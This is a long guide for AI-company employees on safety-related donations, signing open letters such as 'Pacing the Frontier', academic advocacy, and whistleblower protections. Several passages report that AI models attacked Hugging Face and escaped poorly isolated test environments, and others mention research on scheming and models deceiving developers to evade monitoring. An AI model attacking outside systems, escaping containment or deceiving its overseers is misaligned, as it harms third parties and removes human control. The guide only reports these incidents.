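An engineer considering a political gift should expect colleagues and journalists to be able to find it, since the filings include the donor's name and employer. She should use her own money and never accept repayment. Before giving, she can read what the candidate has proposed on AI and ask the campaign what it would do with another $1,000, as she would ask a charity.

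### Whether money is still scarce

Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, describes the wealth that these IPOs could bring to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. An engineer might reasonably wonder why those charities would need her $2,000 donation if they receive that much.

TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion is the sum of the employees' pledges, the match, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which is worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. Most of this money is unlikely to go to AI safety. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and many employees care more about global health or animals.

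The pledges and match alone are worth about $65 billion at $81.91 a share. Suppose, cautiously, that donors deliver half of it, pay out 5% of that each year and send a fifth of the payments to AI safety. The field would receive about $320 million a year, perhaps as much as it spent in total in 2025. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but the objection is probably right about well-known research non-profits from the second half of 2027.

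It is much weaker for the months before then. A group as short of money as Arkose was can't pay salaries this winter with shares its supporters aren't yet allowed to donate.

The objection also fails for political donations. According to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the company has barred its fund from political contributions and lobbying. Charities and donor-advised funds can't donate to campaigns either, so little or none of the $156 billion can reach a candidate. Large new donations from Anthropic's staff also make donors with no ties to the company more valuable to any organisation that has to judge Anthropic impartially.

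More money also won't quickly produce more people who can spend it well. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." An engineer who can judge a technical proposal may soon do more good by advising a rich colleague for ten hours than by giving another $2,000.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

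Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer safety work that doesn't slow Anthropic down. She may sincerely believe that tests and technical research are more useful than a campaign to halt development, but she would benefit financially from believing this whether or not it was true.

The conflict is greatest for organisations that assess the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic recommended that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. If such a non-profit published a finding that lowered Anthropic's share price, it would also reduce its donors' future gifts.

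Pledging shares to charity also gives Anthropic's employees influence inside the company. They receive Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain special matters. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic allots these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged. This influence is another reason for a reviewer to be careful about money from the employees who have pledged the most.

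There is little evidence so far of what these donors will support. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving refused to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, but a funder could also refuse because it disagrees with the group's aims. Anthropic employees have given to Bores and Wiener, who both wrote laws that bind AI companies. These gifts are only weak evidence that the employees give independently of the company, because Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Gifts to people who want something Anthropic opposes would be stronger evidence.

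Organisations have different rules about accepting such money. METR and Tarbell turn much of it away, whereas Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Donors can ask an organisation what its policy is and what share of its budget comes from people who own stock in a company it studies.

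A donor who holds shares in her AI employer can reduce the conflict of interest in her giving. Selling the donated shares at once means her charities don't depend on the share price. Unrestricted grants that run for several years make it harder for her to punish a charity for an unwelcome finding. She can also reserve a fixed part of her giving, say a fifth, for groups her employer would rather she didn't fund, and let someone without AI shares choose them. If nothing she funded has displeased her employer after two years, she should ask that person to choose the recipients of a larger part.

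## Lending one's name and standing

A researcher with a trusted reputation can support AI safety without giving money. She can sign a public statement about AI risk, or use her position to help safety researchers get heard, hired or published. Signing takes only a minute, so a signature's value depends on what other people can infer from it.

### What an endorsement tells people

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning about AI is sound. A safety researcher has signed it, but he already worries about AI, and would have signed with 95% probability if the warning were sound and 85% if it weren't. His signature should raise her estimate only to about 53%. A computer vision professor who usually doubts such warnings might sign 20% of the sound ones and 4% of the others. Her signature should raise the estimate much further:

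(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 83%

These numbers are invented. The safety researcher probably knows the subject better, so his arguments may be worth more than hers even though his signature is worth less. If he refused to sign, that should lower the legislator's estimate to 25%.

Readers learn little from an endorsement that requires no sacrifice from the signer. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 in protest at the industry's rush towards superintelligence. His resignation was far better evidence of how worried he was than the public letter he had earlier signed along with Anthropic's chief executive.

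Self-interest also weakens an endorsement. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One signer, Nvidia, sells the chips that run such models. An endorsement carries less weight outside the signer's expertise. A computer vision professor can judge whether a detector works, but knows no more than other educated people about whether governments could enforce a treaty.

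A thousand signatures aren't a thousand separate pieces of evidence either, because colleagues hear the same arguments and influence each other.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

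The letter had 1,134 signatories by that evening, 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Soon afterwards, one observer compared the list with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are rough figures, and someone who didn't sign may not have seen the letter.

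Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google made a general statement about safety and Meta declined to comment.

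The signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, so its employees who signed were agreeing with their employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, as Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 62 people who signed at Meta had no such encouragement, so each of their signatures is probably stronger evidence to outsiders.

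Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have expected trouble at work, which would suggest that signing openly was risky. An anonymous signature adds to the total but doesn't lend anyone's standing to the request.

The signatories also varied in how well they could judge whether automated research is close. They included the head of OpenAI's pretraining systems, who can see how much of the work AI already does, as well as recruiters and sales staff, who mostly can't. Their job titles are therefore more informative on that question than the total number of signatures.

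### How the wording attracted so many people

Many of the frontier lab employees who signed the open letter disagreed about whether to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi identifies several choices that let them sign the same text. The letter asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. It used "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and it mentioned a loss of control without describing the worst outcomes.

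The signatories' published comments express a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Citing the letter as 1,300 votes for slowing down therefore misrepresents it.

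Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the text clause by clause and thought it much too soft. He objected to "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is basically good and needs only some extra care. He also thought the mention of security measures would make readers believe that ordinary precautions could contain a system far more intelligent than people. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought many signatories would not have signed a text that included the word "stop". Given the signatories' comments, that is probably right.

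News reports don't always preserve careful wording. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by wrongly saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

### What happened afterwards

Some government activity that people might credit to the letter began before it. Senior White House officials had been arguing since May about how closely to review AI models, and then met almost daily to discuss safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July, five days before the letter, and one of them cited the attack on Hugging Face.

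On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists Amodei's main reasons as the growing use of AI to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack, neither of which depended on the letter.

President Trump rejected the idea two days later, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House that month but did not make clear how they would carry it out, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for planning responses to threats from very capable AI, which is quite different from building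 tools to slow its development.

In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published figures for how well its successive models predict text, and proposed that companies use this measure to pace frontier AI development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous projects, The Business Times reports in *‘Beyond our control’*. The article adds that the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections and public worry about AI had made legislation more likely.

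OpenAI's measure is the most likely effect of the letter, since it is the kind of technical tool the signatories requested. But OpenAI had helped write the request, so the influence may have run mainly from the company to the letter. Anthropic's delay is also hard to attribute to the letter, because Anthropic had found serious faults in its own models and training environments in the meantime. The Hugging Face attack probably explains more of what happened that autumn than the letter does.

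The letter may still have made it easier for policymakers to defend taking action. One of thezvi's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public statements by credible people have this effect. Another reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as at OpenAI in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government with little interest in international control. Better evidence of the letter's effect would be an official who changed a decision and cited the letter as a reason.

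### Earlier and later statements

The main public statements since 2023 have asked for very different things.

| Statement | Request | Heads of leading AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority, with no specific action | Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
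| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support work on tools that could slow development | That of Anthropic |

Company leaders have been more willing to sign statements that required less of them. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* makes a similar comparison between the two statements of 2023. The pause letter had support from leading academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the companies didn't pause. The extinction statement, a single sentence that called for no specific action, probably did more to make the subject respectable, because it showed that the people building these systems shared the worry.

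In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries made more precise requests. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they asked companies to keep models with hacking skills off all outside networks by default. They also asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models, and for companies to report every failure to that body. A company can check within a day whether it meets the first request. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, as saying the group consulted people in both AI and security before drafting the requests.

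Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Infostart reports that he thought the recent incidents showed engineering mistakes, not a threat to humanity's existence. Outsiders can learn little from his refusal, because he has long doubted such threats. His reason is also compatible with most of the requests, since better containment remedies engineering mistakes.

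### Whether expert statements change minds

No published experiment seems to have tested one of these letters on the public or on AI researchers. The closest evidence about experts is Field's small reading test, which found no clear effect on researchers' concern.

Research on climate change gives some idea of how the public might respond to a letter about AI. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Compared with a control group, they gave higher estimates of the level of agreement among scientists, and believed in and worried about climate change slightly more, but their support for public action did not rise. AI researchers agree with each other far less than climate scientists do, so a letter about AI would probably have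 an even smaller effect.

Endorsements can also damage the endorser. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) describes an experiment in which some Americans were told that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, while the endorsement had little apparent effect on anyone's view of the candidates. A researcher who signs a party-political statement about AI may likewise lose the attention of the people she most needs to reach. A technical request, such as keeping test machines offline, is less risky in this way.

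Most of the public may not need persuading. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Letters may matter more to legislators who need an authority to quote. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Meta's chief AI officer warned of approaching superintelligence later in 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak before Congress regulated the industry. She used the warning to argue for a pause, and nothing in the article suggests that it changed her mind.

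### Hype, incumbents and inaction

Some critics think these letters are advertising. A company that warns it may soon automate AI research is also telling investors how good its models are, and Anthropic sold shares to the public less than four months after its chief executive signed. This is a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies. There was some in this case, since Hugging Face detected the attack itself and outside researchers later investigated it.

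A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiments measured opinions just after people read a headline, so they can't show whether newspapers or legislators neglect other problems.

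Regulation may also protect the companies that ask for it. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese article, argues that stricter rules would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would strengthen the largest ones, though it accepts that the signatories had seen real dangers. Some signatories shared the worry, including Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also break American competition law, because it resembles a cartel that limits output.

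This is a good argument against some rules, but not all. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs costs the leading companies more than a newcomer. And not all large companies want regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk lobbied Trump against a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and stalled it. Musk had publicly supported Amodei's call at about the same time, so a public endorsement may commit someone to very little.

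Other critics focus on who organises the letters. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces effective altruism's links to Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two non-profits that helped with *Pacing the Frontier*. Such links are a reason to read the letter closely, but they don't make its claims false. The article also wrongly describes the letter as a request to slow down.

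The most serious criticism is that people can sign instead of doing anything more. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that people who gave a cause token support in public were less likely to give it substantial help afterwards than people who gave the same support in private. The studies involved small favours to charities, so the result may not hold for researchers and their own field. A researcher can guard against stopping at a signature by choosing one further action before she signs.

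### Deciding whether to sign

1. Check every sentence. If a letter makes six independent claims and the signer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all six are true is only 53% (0.9 to the power of 6). She should know which claim is weakest and ask the organisers to soften it. If they refuse, and the argument depends on that claim, she shouldn't sign.
2. Find the request. A clear one says who should do what, and lets an outsider tell later whether they did it. It helps to write the headline a hurried journalist might give the letter, and to decide whether she could live with it.
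3. Practise defending it. She should be able to explain the letter to a sceptical colleague for five minutes without notes, including the best reason not to sign. She should also be ready to say which parts lie outside her expertise.
4. Look up who wrote the letter, who paid for it and who would gain if the request succeeded.

Suppose the researcher who built the detector for unfamiliar photographs receives the October letter on containment. She confirms from the companies' own reports that models broke out of badly isolated test environments. She knows little about network security, so she asks the colleague in hospital security who reviewed her last paper, and he says that keeping such models offline by default is normal caution. But she is bothered by the organisers' claim that future incidents will be far more damaging without immediate changes, which she thinks is likely but not certain.

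The request doesn't depend on that sentence, so she signs and posts a short note on her website explaining her reservation. About 70 of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* likewise added comments. Then she asks the person who runs her department's computers whether students' AI agents can reach the internet during tests, which may do as much good as signing. All of this takes her about two hours.

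Letters about employees' own rights or a particular contract carry different legal risks, and anyone asked to sign one should get advice first.

### Using standing inside an institution

A professor or research manager has influence over colleagues that she couldn't get by signing a public letter. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered work on aligning AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion of it to the suspicion people feel towards a religious recruiter. Saphra says the subject is now very popular with students, so a respected colleague's support probably makes the most difference in departments where it isn't popular yet.

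Inviting a speaker is the easiest way to start. The host should choose someone with an experiment to present and ask a sceptical colleague to respond, so that the audience sees the work tested. Co-authoring is a bigger commitment, because the established researcher puts her name to results that may be wrong. She should do a real part of the work, such as designing the comparisons, and decline if the other authors only want her name.

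Hiring and tenure probably matter most, since one permanent professor may train dozens of researchers. Committees often count papers at well-known venues and ask outside experts for letters, but a safety researcher's main achievement may be a set of tests that several companies use. A committee member can request a letter from someone who has used the tests, and a letter writer can explain what they revealed that earlier tests had missed. Neither should ask the committee to lower its standard. Nobody seems to have measured how much such support changes a department, but a candidate is clearly at a disadvantage if the committee can't interpret their work.

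### The argument about insularity

Safety researchers need critics from outside their field as well as supporters, because a closed group can mistake a popular idea for an established one. Transformer argues that the field has become dangerously closed. Many of its researchers depend on the same few funders, live in the same few cities and publish on their own forums. Some told Krueger they saw no reason to publish at the usual conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

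Transformer cites a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its authors, who take the risk seriously, compare research on scheming with studies of ape language from some fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. Most papers that claim to find scheming come from a small group who already expected dangerous AI. Their findings may be right, but confirmation from someone who expected the opposite would be worth more than another paper from the same group.

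The usual reply is that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Most machine learning researchers now post papers online before review. Reviewing is also unpaid and often done badly, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot.

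The reply justifies publishing before review, but not showing drafts only to friends. A group can post its paper today, send it to a conference, and ask a mainstream researcher to look for faults in the meantime. The researcher could offer to review one safety paper every three months, finish within two weeks, and let the authors publish her report next to the paper. She should be as willing to publish a negative report as a positive one, because readers will learn far more from her approval if she has already rejected several safety papers.

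## Objecting, refusing and reporting

Public letters mostly concern the industry as a whole. An employee who has seen something wrong in her own company's work has a harder decision, because her employer may punish her for repeating things outsiders don't know. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's employer to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Many objections can be settled long before that point. The legal points below are general information, not legal advice, and anyone thinking of going outside the company should see an employment lawyer first.

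### Seven options in rising order of cost

1. Ask a question in a review. "Has anyone run the hacking test on this version?" accuses nobody and lets a colleague correct an oversight without embarrassment. One log entry or test result is enough evidence. The question stays inside the company, so confidentiality is rarely a problem.
2. Object in writing. The note should say what she saw and when, which rule or promise it conflicts with, and what she wants done by what date. She should label guesses as guesses and send the note to someone who can make the decision. If the company later punishes her, the date on the note will help to show why. She shouldn't copy confidential files to a personal account, because that gives her employer a separate reason to dismiss her.
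3. Send management a joint letter. Signatories should be able to vouch for the facts in it, and they should request something management could actually grant. US labour law protects most employees below management level when they act together over pay or working conditions, but it may not cover a letter about what customers do with a product. It's safest to assume that someone will leak the letter, and to keep trade secrets out of it.
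4. Refuse a task. She should name the exact task, keep a record of the instruction in the company's own systems and offer to do other work. A developer quoted in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) says many organisations will move someone off a project they object to. But most US employers can dismiss a person who refuses an instruction, unless the instruction was to break the law.
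5. Report to a regulator. She needs dates, first-hand observations and the rule she thinks the company broke. In the United States, a confidentiality agreement generally can't stop someone from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government. Federal law also protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely for that purpose. It doesn't excuse taking documents she had no right to see.
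6. Go public. Journalists will want documents or a second witness. Many whistleblower laws give little or no protection at this stage, and the company can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to take that risk. An AI engineer should also leave out any detail that would help an attacker.
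7. Resign. She loses her salary, any shares that haven't vested and her view of what happens next, while her duty of confidentiality continues. She should save her own employment contract and share agreements, and have a lawyer read any exit papers before she signs them.

The order is rough. Someone with savings and another job offer may find it easier to resign than to refuse a task and stay.

### What engineers do with ethical concerns

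In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they'd had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The study shows how the engineers tried to address their concerns and what stopped them, but it can't show how common such concerns are because the participants volunteered.

Concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the business into question. One interviewee found a possible fault in a safety simulation for lifting cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had happened recently, and his employer investigated at once and traced the fault to a data-entry error. In another job, the same man had to round off map coordinates in software that decided which houses could get flood insurance. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to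 fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender never raised his concern, because doing so would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

Engineers sometimes succeeded by giving a reason the company already cared about. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would help with surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they agreed to build a simpler system that checks whether two photographs show the same person. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) collects reasons why organisations abandon AI projects and finds that many of them, such as cost, poor performance or legal risk, have nothing to do with ethics. An engineer who objects to a release could therefore also argue that a recall would be expensive, if she believes it. If she hides her main reason, managers may solve the problem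 she named without addressing the one that worries her.

Refusal had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. Others asked for different work, which was easier for senior people at firms with many projects. A few pretended to work on the task or deliberately did it badly. That is a poor choice for anyone worried about safety, because bad software can hurt its users and the company never learns that anyone objected.

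Resigning could stop a project when nobody else was able to finish it. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the work after he left. Another engineer turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else.

Engineers with debts, dependants or a visa tied to their employer felt much less able to object. Some also found it harder to object when their boss was friendly. Several described anxiety or depression, and one was sick in the car park before work. Finding colleagues with the same concern helped, which is another reason to talk to a few people before confronting a manager.

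Someone who refuses to build a feature may find that colleagues are willing to build it. According to IT Brew, Norwegian researchers surveyed 421 developers, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a tool for watching citizens. More than half regretted the social effects of something they had worked on at their current company.

### Where employees' power comes from

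AI companies need people with rare skills, and those people can easily find other jobs. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites earlier research that attributes the success of past protests to this shortage and to a shared culture among AI workers. If that is right, employees should have the most influence when many of them could leave at once and the company would lose little by agreeing to their demands.

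The protest against Project Maven met both conditions. The contract to analyse drone footage was small for a company of Google's size, and more than 4,000 people eventually signed the protest letter. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018, Google agreed not to renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. By then, other companies had taken on work for Maven. The employees had changed one decision and one policy, but management could still reverse the policy. Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Reis reports that resistance among AI workers seems to have weakened in recent years, though the evidence for this comes mostly from outside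 academic research.

OpenAI's staff had even more power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. He returned within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they could have left at little risk, which made the threat credible. They also had a financial motive, since Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that their shares could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI developed like an ordinary start-up. The board had legal authority over OpenAI but could not run it without staff. Employees may not be a reliable check on AI companies, since their most effective action so far removed most of the people whose job was to supervise one.

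In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's employees had little to object to, because their leaders had taken the position that most of the protesters wanted.

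The main action came from staff at Anthropic's competitors. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold the same two limits. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, then added wording against domestic surveillance after staff and the public criticized it. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned over the deal. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

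Customers were complaining too, so nobody can say how much employees influenced the new wording. The employees did not stop the deal. By refusing it, OpenAI would have lost far more business than Google lost by giving up Maven, and would have run a greater risk of being treated as Anthropic had been. These cases suggest that employees can often win minor concessions from a company, but they need a believable threat to leave together before it will give up something it badly wants.

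### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A company can also weaken its employees' position by restricting what they may say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to reveal the ban. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox then published the terms. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

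Such an agreement does harm even if the company never enforces it. When a safety researcher leaves without comment, outsiders can't tell whether she is content or has signed away her right to object. For the same reason, praise from former staff becomes worthless as evidence.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter that became known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies for four things:

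- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no punishment for going public after other routes have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal.

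Platformer was sympathetic but found the accusations short on detail. The only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article came from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but readers who already doubted the danger had no new reason to change their minds. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had the most success with the complaint about the exit agreements, which was backed by documents and got results within days.

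### California: who the law protects

California has since acted on part of the letter's argument. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advised the state's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that clear whistleblower protections would reveal more than companies choose to publish. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, includes such protections. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

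The protections apply only to a "covered employee", which the full text of the law, reproduced by the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. A member of a risk team is clearly covered. An engineer who speeds up training probably isn't, even if she is the first to notice the danger. An engineer who runs monitoring or security could argue that she is, but courts haven't yet settled who qualifies. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

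Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

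Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers workers in every industry. It protects people who report a suspected breach of law to the authorities or to someone at the company who can investigate it, and people who refuse to take part in a breach. SB 53 states that these rights remain in force for employees it doesn't cover.

| What she reports, to the attorney general or a manager | Covered employee | Any other engineer at the company |
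|---|---|---|
| A breach of the law | Protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected by either law |

An ordinary engineer is better off than the second row suggests, because SB 53 made several kinds of carelessness illegal. A frontier company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every frontier company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees her company ignore its published plan has a breach to report, so it is worth reading the plan in advance.

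SB 53 also requires the larger companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. The law's standard of proof in court favors employees. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

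The penalties are weaker. A company pays at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be fined. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Neither law protects an engineer who goes to a newspaper.

### The European Union and US federal law

European rules cover more people. A 2019 EU directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Firms with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers may also report directly to a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025.

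The directive also protects a worker who goes public, for example to the press, if she has already reported to a regulator and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. Her disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law or an attempt to get around it. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger may well be breaking that law. Each country has written the directive into its own law, and the details differ.

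The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect people who report dangers to public safety, even when no law is broken. Unless Congress passes it, an engineer has federal whistleblower protection only if an existing law covers her concern.

Securities law may be the most useful. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks to investors, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If a company tells investors that it tests every model before release and an engineer knows that it doesn't, she may have evidence of securities fraud. The law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud internally or to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays whistleblowers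 10% to 30% of large penalties that result from their information. These awards are rare. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

### How whistleblowers fare

Legal protection often comes too late to prevent harm. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The ranges below allow for cases where the facts were unclear.

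| Outcome | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
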